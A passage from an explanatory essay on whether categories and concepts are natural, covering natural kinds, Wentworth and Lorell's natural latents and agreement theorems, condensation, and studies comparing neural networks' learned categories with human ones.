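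The probabilistic definition of a cluster doesn't use distances, so Kleinberg's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. If we record weights in ounces instead of grams, we rescale one axis, but weight and wingspan are still independent once we know the species. John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents aims to use this independence to avoid relying on a measure of distance. However, a learner that looks for independence still has to find its variables, and more than one set may work.

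### Features that fit the data equally well

In the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers hoped that a network could discover the right features from unlabelled images. They wanted a "disentangled" representation, in which one number tracks an object's size, another its colour, and so on. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the data or the learner.

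Suppose, for example, that size and colour vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. A network could instead use their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of two. These mixed features are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The network can recover size and colour from them when it produces an image, so it gives every image the same probability as a network that uses size and colour directly. We therefore can't work out which features are the right ones from unlabelled images, however many we collect. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting points and settings often mattered more than the choice among the proposed methods.

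Researchers then worked out which assumptions would be enough. In 2020, Locatello and other colleagues showed that a learner can separate the factors if it is given pairs of images that differ in only some of the factors, as frames of a video do. In 2022, Kivva and colleagues showed that single unlabelled images can be enough if the hidden factors form bell-shaped clusters and the network has a certain common design. The learner then recovers the factors, except that the axes may be stretched, shifted or turned. So clusters may be easier to recover than individual features. In the example of size and colour, mixing the features only turns the axes, so the distances between points stay the same. A learner might therefore find the right clusters without an axis for size.

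### What our interests can choose

Defenders of the cluster account can accept that the choice of features depends on people's interests. They reply that once people have chosen the features, the world determines which clusters exist. Ancient sailors, for example, had reason to group dolphins with salmon and sharks, while biologists group them with monkeys and horses. Suppose we describe animals by four numbers, the first two about body shape and the last two about reproduction. Fish are centred on [1, 2, 2, 1] and land mammals on [8, 9, 9, 10], and a dolphin is at [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2]. On the first two numbers, the dolphin is 0.14 from the centre of the fish and almost 10 from the centre of the mammals. On the last two, it is 0.22 from the centre of the mammals and more than 11 from the centre of the fish.

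If we use all four numbers, the dolphin is 9.8 from the mammals and 11.6 from the fish. But if we multiply the squared differences in body shape by 1.5, it becomes closer to the fish. The critics are right that the weights can decide which group a dolphin belongs to, but they don't change what dolphins are like. Someone who hears that a dolphin is a sea creature can correctly guess that it has fins and a streamlined body. If they also guess that it lays eggs, because about 97% of known fish species do, they will be wrong regardless of their interests.

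The cost of a bad category can also be measured. Suppose that two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one third have high pay and a grand title. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record something, and for pay it is ⅔ × log₂(3/2) + ⅓ × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits. For titles it is the same. Because each title goes with only one level of pay, recording both also takes just 0.918 bits. The information that a title carries about pay is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the entropy of both together:

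0.918 + 0.918 − 0.918 = 0.918 bits

Now suppose that employers give grand titles to half of the people in low-paid jobs, without changing anything else. One third of jobs have low pay and a modest title, one third have low pay and a grand title, and one third have high pay and a grand title. The separate entropies are still 0.918 bits, but recording both now takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits:

0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.252 bits

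A grand title like "vice president" used to guarantee high pay, but now half the people who hold one are highly paid. Employers were free to redefine the title, but once they did, people could no longer draw the same inferences from it.

This reply works less well if we can choose any features. The number 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342 in size, but if we only care whether a number is odd or even, 2 is the same as 12,342 and different from 3, and neither grouping is a mistake. Likewise, mice and elephants form a cluster if the only features are grey skin and relatively large ears. That cluster would mislead someone who wanted to know how big an animal is, but it might be useful to a biologist studying a predator that has trouble seeing grey animals and that large-eared animals can hear coming. A photographer may be happy with one category for all snakes with red and yellow stripes, but anyone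 who handles them needs to separate the venomous coral snake from the harmless scarlet kingsnake.

But knowing a few of a bird's features helps us predict many of the others, whereas knowing that a number is even tells us nothing about its size. Suppose that two equally common species differ in many features, and that each feature independently has its species' usual value in 90% of birds. A learner that classifies birds by the majority of nine of these features misclassifies fewer than one bird in a thousand. Another learner that uses nine different features does just as well, so the two disagree about fewer than two birds in a thousand. When features are this redundant, it hardly matters which ones a learner uses.

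### Kinds and their causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain why some features reliably go together by describing a natural kind as a cluster of properties with causal connections. Some of the properties may make the others more likely, or the same mechanisms may produce them all. Robins resemble one another because they share ancestors and breed with one another, and because natural selection acts on them in similar ways. They can form a natural kind even if no single property is common to every robin. Boyd's account gives a reason to distrust the category of grey animals with large ears. As far as anyone knows, no common cause links these traits with other traits in both mice and elephants, so we shouldn't expect the category to support further predictions.

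Causes can justify splitting a category too. Suppose doctors discovered that chronic fatigue syndrome was two diseases with similar symptoms but different causes, each needing its own treatment. A single category would still fit the symptoms, but doctors would have good reason to use two.

This is a better answer to the critics than convexity, because what causes what does not depend on how anyone draws the axes. It doesn't fully answer Goodman, since we have to learn about causes from observations, and someone who used "grue" could describe the causes in those terms too. It also doesn't select a single set of kinds. Dolphins cluster with sharks because moving through water favours streamlined bodies and fins, and with horses because both inherited milk production from a common ancestor. Boyd accepted that the kinds a field needs depend partly on what it is trying to explain and predict.

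John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, argues more radically that there are many legitimate ways to divide up living things and that none is best for all purposes. He calls this view promiscuous realism. When he first argued for it, botanists put garlic and onions in the lily family, but cooks had no reason to think of garlic as a lily. He counts himself a realist because the similarities cooks rely on are real, and so are the ones botanists rely on.

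Dupré seems to be right that there is often more than one good way to sort things, but this leaves far less freedom than the critics suggest. Nearly all possible groupings of ten animals would be useless for predicting anything about them. It is useful to group dolphins with fish for some purposes and with mammals for others, but not with garlic for any ordinary purpose. For species like robins, whose features mostly share the same causes, almost any reasonable choice of features gives the same cluster. The choice matters more where different causes produce different groups of features, as in dolphins, or where things vary continuously, without gaps. People also have to choose how finely to sort, since robins, songbirds and birds are all clusters.

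An agent's interests can settle some questions about which features count, and it might learn from rewards which features deserve more weight. But an agent with different interests or senses could settle those questions differently. The two agents would probably agree about how to classify robins but might disagree about whether dolphins belong with sharks.

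## When two learners must find the same clusters

People who disagree about how to classify dolphins still use the word "robin" for the same birds. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done the most to develop, even very different learners normally agree in this way on most human concepts. If so, an AI system trained only to predict its observations should learn something close to our concept of a robin.

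Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, raise Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have nothing in common internally. They accept that this is possible but think models usually converge. Their evidence comes partly from neural networks and partly from the fact that people manage to talk to one another.

### Learning a word from a few examples

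Children often learn roughly what a word means from a few examples, sometimes one. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, conclude from this that a word can't have very many possible meanings. Suppose a child sees a million bits at a time and could attach the word "robin" to any rule that assigns yes or no to each possible scene. There are 2^1,000,000 possible scenes, so there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such rules. Each labelled example supplies one yes/no answer, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

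The child must therefore have done nearly all the learning before hearing the word. If it has already sorted the birds it sees into clusters, it only has to learn which cluster the word names, and one example of each cluster may be enough. The meanings also have to match between speakers. When Carol says that the fox jumped, Alice and Bob each update their own model of the world, and conversation works only if the two updates correspond.

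A critic can agree that children start with strong expectations but deny that there are only a few possible meanings. A child could allow for an unlimited number of meanings if it thought some were much more likely than others. If the child initially gave the right meaning a probability of one in a million, about 20 well-chosen yes/no examples could single it out, however many unlikely candidates there were. Two children would understand each other if they started with similar expectations, which might come from similar brains and upbringings.

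This objection seems right. How quickly children learn words shows that they share strong expectations, but not that those expectations come from the world. It therefore gives little reason to think that a machine would share them. To expect that, we need a condition under which any two learners would have to agree.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's condition is about a latent variable, Λ, and the parts of what an agent observes, X₁, X₂ and so on. The parts might be a bird's features, or the states of a garden at different times. Λ is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions:

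- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given Λ. With two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: an observer can recover Λ while ignoring any one part.

Mediation is the same independence that a mixture model assumes within each cluster, so redundancy is the new condition. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell use a stronger version, in which each part is enough to recover Λ on its own. With only two parts, the two versions are the same, because ignoring one part leaves just the other.

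The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Any chunk of the gas large enough to measure gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature meets the redundancy condition. It also meets the mediation condition because once we know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant one. A list of every molecule's position and speed would mediate too, but nobody could recover it from one chunk. Whether the gas is above freezing is easy to recover from any chunk, but it doesn't mediate, since one chunk's exact temperature would still help us predict another's.

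Most natural latents are approximate, and two errors measure how far they are from exact. The mediation error is the number of bits of information the parts still carry about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error for a part, written H(Λ | Xᵢ), is the average number of bits of Λ that remain uncertain after someone has seen only that part.

In the earlier example of two equally common species, each feature has its usual value in 90% of birds. Suppose there are ten such features. A bird's species carries one bit of information, and a single feature leaves 0.47 bits uncertain. The species is therefore a poor natural latent if we treat each feature as a separate part that must identify the species on its own. But if we divide the features into two groups of five, each group leaves only 0.04 bits uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same kind of grouping for a die of unknown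 bias. They treat 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias and a single roll doesn't.

### Why the latents must match

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but use different latents, A and B. Alice's latent meets the redundancy condition exactly, so she can compute A from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, so once he knows B, learning X₁ doesn't change his prediction of X₂.

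It follows that once B is known, the value of A computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. So there is only one possible value of A for each value of B, which means B determines A.

If Bob's latent also meets the redundancy condition and Alice's also meets the mediation condition, the same argument shows that A determines B. Each latent then determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling.

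When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(A | B) ≤ mediation error of B + redundancy error of A for X₁ + redundancy error of A for X₂

In the example of the two species, the mediation error is zero and each group of five features leaves 0.04 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knew Bob's label for a bird would therefore have less than 0.09 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

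Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, he learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. His latent then determines hers only if she can compute hers from X₁ alone. He could also use X₂, so she must be able to compute hers from X₂ alone too.

If Bob used X₁ in this way, he would hardly have the concept of a robin. He would have something like a photograph, from which someone else could work out that the bird was a robin. So Alice's guarantee is fairly weak if she knows only that Bob's latent mediates. For them to share a concept, Bob's latent must also be natural.

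Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect a learner to use a natural latent. A natural latent contains less information than any other variable that mediates between the parts, so a learner that can store or transmit only a little will tend to use it. It also contains more information than any other variable that can be recovered from every part, which makes it useful to a learner that can't rely on any single input. They present this as an intuition and haven't proved it for any particular kind of learner.

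### Two runs on the same flowers

Wentworth and Lorell tried the theorem on measurements of the length and width of sepals and petals from about 150 irises. Lorell fitted a mixture model to them twice, using expectation-maximization from different starting points, with the first run standing in for Alice and the second for Bob. The model used a bell curve for each measurement in each cluster and treated the measurements as independent within clusters, so the mediation error was zero by construction. To check redundancy, they calculated how much information about a flower's cluster would be lost by ignoring each measurement in turn.

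| Measurement ignored | Bits lost, first run | Bits lost, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

Before rounding, the losses add up to 0.168 bits in the first run and 0.246 in the second. Some flowers are hard to classify even with all four measurements, which leaves another 0.099 bits of the label uncertain in each run. The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows one run's label can be about the other's:

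First run's label, given the second's: 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits

Second run's label, given the first's: 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits

In a direct comparison of the labels, the uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions. Each label contains about 1.57 bits, close to the 1.585 bits of a choice among three equally common clusters. Knowing one run's label therefore removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

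The example shows that people can calculate these errors for real data and get a useful limit, but it is a very easy test of convergence. Both runs used the same algorithm, the same flowers and the same four measurements. Even so, their predictions about new flowers differed slightly. The theorem requires identical predictions, but Wentworth and Lorell had to ignore the difference because they didn't know how to allow for it. The mediation error is also zero in the model but may not be in real irises, where a flower with long petals for its species might well have wide ones too.

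### Agreeing on the parts

Critics who think clusters are arbitrary object that a learner could have described the world using other features. Natural latents partly avoid this problem, because they don't depend on how an agent describes each part of the world. Bob could even use "grue" and "bleen". As long as he knows when he saw an emerald, he can translate "grue" into "green" or "blue", so he and Alice would still find the same natural latents.

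But the theorem applies only if Bob makes the same predictions as Alice. If he expects emeralds to be blue from next year and she doesn't, it doesn't apply. Because the theorem assumes this agreement, it doesn't answer Goodman's question about why we should expect emeralds to stay green.

How the agents divide the world into parts also matters. A learner that replaces size and colour with their sum and difference has different parts, and a latent that is natural over size and colour may not be natural over the sum and difference. Wentworth falls back on assuming that all agents come to share a notion of which things are near each other in space and time. They can then treat the state of the world at each place and time as a part, even if they describe that state differently. This assumes much less than a shared list of features, and it seems plausible for animals and robots. A language model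 trained only on text would have to infer places and times from the words.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch how more familiar concepts could be built on this assumption, using the example of a rigid, moving teacup made of particles. The cup's shape never changes, so an observer can recover it from any single moment. If the cup moves unpredictably, its shape is also the only feature of its current state that helps predict its state much later. The shape is therefore a natural latent over times. The cup's path is a natural latent over particles, because anyone who knows the shape can work out the whole cup's path from the path of a single particle.

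This only covers one particular cup. To explain the word "teacup", Wentworth and Lorell suppose that an agent clusters the shapes of many objects, and that nouns for rigid objects refer to these clusters. Verbs would refer to clusters of paths, such as falling freely. They admit they haven't said which features of a shape count when an agent compares two cups, and call this probably the biggest gap in the model. So the critics' question also applies to categories, which most everyday nouns refer to.

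Research on identifiability addresses a similar question: when can a network recover hidden factors such as size and colour? In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) look for conditions under which a machine can recover the true concepts by comparing diverse observations. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept Modulation Models* that most existing guarantees apply only to a particular kind of model. Natural latents have an advantage here because Alice can check both conditions in her own model without knowing what kind of model Bob has.

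### Almost the same predictions

In practice, two learners never make exactly the same predictions. Even when their predictions are close, their natural latents need not be close. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Suppose a cable carries messages of a million bits. The output is a copy of the input if the cable works and random if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, that it is broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and gives the same probability that it works.

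For Alice, the message is a natural latent, because she can almost certainly read it at either end and it accounts for everything the two ends share. For Bob, the two ends seem to share nothing, so his natural latent is a variable that contains no information. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits more than Bob's.

Alice's and Bob's probability distributions differ by only about 50 bits as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions. If Bob saw the first 50 bits of the output match the input, he would think the cable about equally likely to be working or broken. After 100 matching bits, he would be as confident as Alice. With a longer message and smaller probabilities, we can make the conditions hold as precisely as we like while the latents differ by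 far more than the predictions do.

Some commenters doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can lead scientists to divide up a system in a completely new way, even if its result takes only a few bits to state. Another suggested that a realistic agent would have one set of concepts for a working cable and another for a broken one, rather than look for one latent to cover both. It would then decide how likely each possibility was. Alice and Bob would have the same concepts and disagree only about which ones applied.

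That answer works well for the cable, where the two possibilities are obvious, but it would help less if an agent didn't realize that its predictions mixed two very different models of the world. Alice and Bob don't agree in any ordinary sense, since she expects the output to match the input and he doesn't. The example shows that this particular measure of closeness can't guarantee that two agents have similar natural latents.

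Wentworth and Lorell later found a partial repair. An agent can construct a latent by replacing each part of its data with a random draw from what the other parts predict. This removes whatever is peculiar to one part and keeps what the parts share. If two agents both construct their latents this way, having similar predictions limits how much their latents can differ in what they imply about the data. But the limit gets looser as the number of parts grows, and Wentworth and Lorell call it "mediocre". In the 2025 online discussion of *Natural latents*, they said they still had no version of the main theorem that tolerates small differences in predictions.

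Another approach uses no probabilities. In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026), Wentworth supposes that two agents have each found close to the shortest program that reproduces the same data, such as observations of a person. One program builds a library of physics and uses it to generate the data. The other does the same with a library of beliefs and preferences. He argues that there must be a third program, about as short, that builds both libraries and generates the data from the two together. A program close to the shortest can contain almost nothing that the data don't determine, so a very short program can recover each library from the data.

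Commenters questioned whether the third program would make real use of both libraries. Wentworth replied that if the libraries have nothing in common, the final step has to be much shorter with both than with either alone. He calls the result by itself "kind of toy". The result also supports a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It would show that one model can contain both agents' concepts, but those concepts might still be quite different from each other.

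### What noise does to a shared concept

Agents whose predictions agree perfectly may still have no exact natural latent to find. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives a simple example. Alice sees the result of a fair coin toss, and Bob sees the same result, except that 1% of the time he sees a fresh toss instead. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but Alice and Bob can no longer each work out something informative alone and be certain that the other has worked out the same thing.

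Two results from the 1970s explain why a little noise is usually enough to rule out an exact natural latent. Péter Gács and János Körner studied the most information that both observers can extract with certainty, which corresponds to redundancy. Aaron Wyner studied the least information needed to account for everything their observations have in common, which corresponds to mediation. If Bob's copy is wrong 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's quantity is zero and Wyner's is 0.873 bits, while the mutual information between their observations is 0.531 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

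The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how close two observers can get if their correlated measurements follow bell curves. If a latent accounts for the whole correlation, neither observer can fully recover the latent from their own measurement. The amount each observer can't recover approaches half a bit as the two measurements become more alike, and it disappears only if the measurements are identical.

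The same thing happens with Wentworth and Lorell's die. Suppose Alice has seen 500 rolls and Bob another 500. The die's bias explains all the correlation between their results. But adding Bob's rolls would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate, which would give her half a bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she has already seen. Observers can do better by accepting a latent that leaves some of the correlation unexplained. For highly correlated normal variables, the best compromise has an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition.

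Half a bit is a small loss if the shared concept contains dozens of bits, but it would be serious if the concept contained only the answer to a yes/no question. The two species of bird don't have this problem. As an observer learns more of a bird's features, the uncertainty about its species shrinks towards zero, because nothing lies between the two species. The theory therefore gives better support for agreement about robins, which form a separate clump, than for agreement about exactly how biased a die is.

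### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable shared by all the parts, but most concepts are relevant to only some of what an agent observes. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives each latent a scope, the set of observations it is about. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Abram Demski contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation sorts the information into separate pieces, so an agent can answer a typical question by looking at just a few of them.

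Kirchner (2026) illustrates the idea in *Elementary condensation* with three-word texts. A coin toss decides whether a text is about animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" in an animal text, and "hammer" or "saw" in a tool text. The topic carries one bit of information, and so does each word once the topic is known. An agent has to store this information so that it can reconstruct each word from the latents whose scope includes that word.

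We score an arrangement by choosing some of the words and counting the bits in every latent whose scope includes at least one of them. The first two words together contain three bits because they share the topic.

| How the agent stores the text | Bits read to answer a question about words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word separately | 4 |
| The topic with scope {1, 2, 3}, and each word's remaining bit separately | 3 |
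| The topic with scope {2, 3}, and word 1 in full | 4 |

In the first and third arrangements, the agent reads the topic twice. The second arrangement has the best possible score for every question. The topic is also a natural latent over the three words, since any one word reveals the topic and the words are independent given the topic.

Eisenstat proved that if two agents both have arrangements with perfect scores, their latents must match in a certain way. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain that if we collect all of each agent's latents with a given scope or a wider one, each agent's collection determines the other's. Two agents might therefore agree on everything they know about robins, including facts about birds in general, but divide it differently between "robin" and "bird". Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement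 theorem for natural latents is the special case in which a single latent covers everything.

A perfect score requires every observation in a latent's scope to reveal that latent on its own, which is as demanding as the strong version of redundancy. Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect scores, where some of the information in one agent's latent can appear in several neighbouring latents of the other agent. Kirchner has used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but has not tested whether two arrangements that score well contain the same concepts.

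In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) says he would like less artificial examples of data that the theory fits well. One difficulty is that the world often has structure at every scale. In a picture of a tree, for instance, an agent might have one latent for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches. It is hard to say how much of a branch the agent has to see before it knows the shape of the tree, so there may be no clean boundary between the latents.

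Eisenstat's simplest example is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly tosses a coin and steps left or right. One agent might summarize the walk by the position halfway through, then the positions at the quarter points, and so on. Another might choose different times. Both would describe the walk equally well, yet they might have no latents in common. In such cases, he expects each latent of one agent to be nearly determined by a few of the other's. If concepts like "robin" work this way too, a person looking for one in an AI system might have to combine several of the system's latents.

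## What has been measured in trained networks

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two learners must share a concept, but nobody has proved that real learners meet those conditions. Researchers have therefore compared trained networks with people and with other networks.

Many of the networks in both comparisons learned from text that people wrote, which weakens the evidence. If a language model puts robins near sparrows, it may have found a cluster in the world, or it may only have learned how people write about birds. Language models also get labels of a kind, because the text they predict contains sentences like "a robin is a bird", even though nobody marks each word with its category. The program in the garden, which never reads or hears a name, has a harder task. Evidence from networks that never learned from text is therefore worth more, though there is less of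 it.

### Language models and Rosch's categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, along with people's typicality ratings, from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They fed the items' names to more than 40 language models and used k-means to sort the resulting embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories.

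They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information. This measure takes the number of bits of information that an item's cluster provides about its category, subtracts the number expected from random clusters, and rescales the result so that a perfect match scores 1 and chance scores 0.

Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for models' input embeddings, before any context is processed, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a fairly small model trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn from which words occur near each other, also rivalled the modern models.

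These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists scores at the input for each set of items. BERT-large gets 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16, and most of the other scores are below 0.1. None is above 0.29, so they can't average 0.45. The models probably agree with people more than chance would predict, but it is unclear by how much.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through training. Its agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. This fits the learning claim, since the model was trained only to predict text. But Word2Vec's success suggests that much of the grouping is already present in the patterns of words people use together.

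They then tested whether the models' embeddings reflect typicality by measuring the similarity between the embedding of each item, such as "robin", and that of its category, such as "bird". They compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The paper's table captions instead describe similarity to the centre of a cluster, so it isn't certain which of the two the figures measure. The table gives some of the results for input embeddings.

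| Model | Rosch's 48 items | Rosch's 552 items | McCloskey and Glucksberg's 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last two models learned by predicting the next word, whereas CLIP learned to match captions with pictures. Most next-word models had correlations below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models roughly capture the boundaries of human categories but not what makes a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

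But the embedding of a single word may be a poor place to look for this knowledge. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested a language model by asking it questions instead. The study used the features the model listed for each concept to estimate the distances between concepts, then compared these with distances estimated from people's answers. The model's distances accounted for 89% of the variance in distances based on people's feature lists, and 78% of the variance in those based on people's judgments of which of three things go together. When the model's distances were estimated from its own judgments of which things go together, the figures were 82% and 80%, respectively. The model evidently had much of the human structure, although how much appeared depended on the task.

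### Whether people's categories are less efficient

The most striking claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues gave each grouping a score, where lower is better:

score = bits needed to say which cluster an item is in + average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster

The first term depends only on the sizes of the clusters. If 16 birds form four clusters of four, the term is 2 bits. If one cluster has 13 birds and the other three have one each, the term is about 1 bit, because a bird picked at random is usually in the big cluster. The second term is small if the items in each cluster lie close together.

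The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly.

This doesn't follow, because the comparison favours the models. Only the models supply positions for the items, so the second term measures distances in a model's space. K-means chooses clusters to make that term small, while people formed their categories without using the model's space. The human categories would probably score worse even if they were perfectly compact in people's own minds. The score also had no clear relation to how well 13 of the models did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (correlation −0.20).

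Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The models they did test are now well behind the best ones. Model size made no clear difference in English, but it did when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They think this is because the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages, which again suggests that the categories come from text.

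### Choosing the odd one out

Other researchers show people photographs of three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The third object affects how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk belong together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. By averaging over many third objects, researchers can estimate how similar any two things seem in general, without asking anyone to name a category.

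The main collection of these judgments, called THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. Researchers can give a network the same test by computing its embeddings of the three photographs, finding the two that are most similar, and counting the third as its choice.

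Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. They computed 20 million choices for the network, then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that would predict the choices. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

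One table listed how similar every pair of objects was for people, and another listed the same for the network. The correlation between the tables was 0.55, so the network's similarities account for about 30% of the variation in people's. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80.

Even dimensions that matched well could differ in which objects scored high on them. Animals in general scored high on people's animal dimension, but on the network's, some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. The network may have learned what tends to appear in photographs of animals as well as what animals look like.

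Mahner and colleagues also asked two experts whether each dimension was about what an object looks like or what kind of thing it is, without telling them which dimensions came from people. Most of the dimensions from people were about kinds, while a larger share of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. The difference was even clearer in the choices, where people and the network often picked the same odd one out for different reasons.

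VGG-16 learned from labels, so on its own it doesn't test the learning claim. Barlow Twins, one of four other networks that Mahner and colleagues checked, is a better test. It learns without labels or text, by producing matching features for two distorted copies of the same photograph. Its dimensions also leaned towards appearance. CLIP leaned that way less than VGG-16 did, which suggests that captions helped it to group objects by kind. If so, some of what makes a network's clusters human-like comes from human language. Even Barlow Twins depends on people, since people chose what to photograph.

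A language model trained only on text can do well on this test. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from Llama 3 70B to predict which photograph people would choose. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers estimated from how often people agree with one another that no method could be right more than about 68% of the time, and the model's predictions fell short of that. Any information the model had about how tomatoes resemble milk came from what people had written.

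Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that the size and design of a vision network had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. The training data and the training task mattered much more. If all good learners converged on human concepts, larger networks should have agreed with people more. The networks represented some concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects. A learner might miss the second group because objects like a crown and a throne look nothing alike and belong together only because of what people do with them.

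### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks could still agree with one another without agreeing with people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, tasks and data are increasingly converging on a single statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a good enough learner will work out what casts them.

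Huh and colleagues measure agreement between two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and averaging the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more visual tasks agreed more with each other than the weaker ones did.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Each of about a thousand items had ten neighbours in each network, so this score means the two lists shared 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. They leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

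"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. A network that has to do more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also proves that, in an idealized world, certain learners end up with embeddings in which the similarity of two things equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. Suppose that robins appear in 1% of scenes, worms appear in 1%, and both appear in 0.1%. Chance predicts both in only 0.01% of scenes, so they occur together ten times as often as expected, and the logarithm is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, a learner that sees the pictures and a learner that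 reads the descriptions will arrive at the same similarities.

The real world doesn't meet this condition. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. But they found that agreement increased with longer, more detailed captions.

One of their experiments used no text, only counts of how often different colours occurred together in small photographs. Those counts were enough to recover roughly the same arrangement of colours that people perceive, and language models gave a similar one. This is good evidence that some of the similarities people perceive can be learned from the world, although cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes.

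### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of agreement give large networks higher scores for two reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned.

The first reason is width, the number of values in each embedding. When there are many values and few items, two sets of random numbers will match to some extent by chance, so wider networks can seem more alike. The second reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a good match, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

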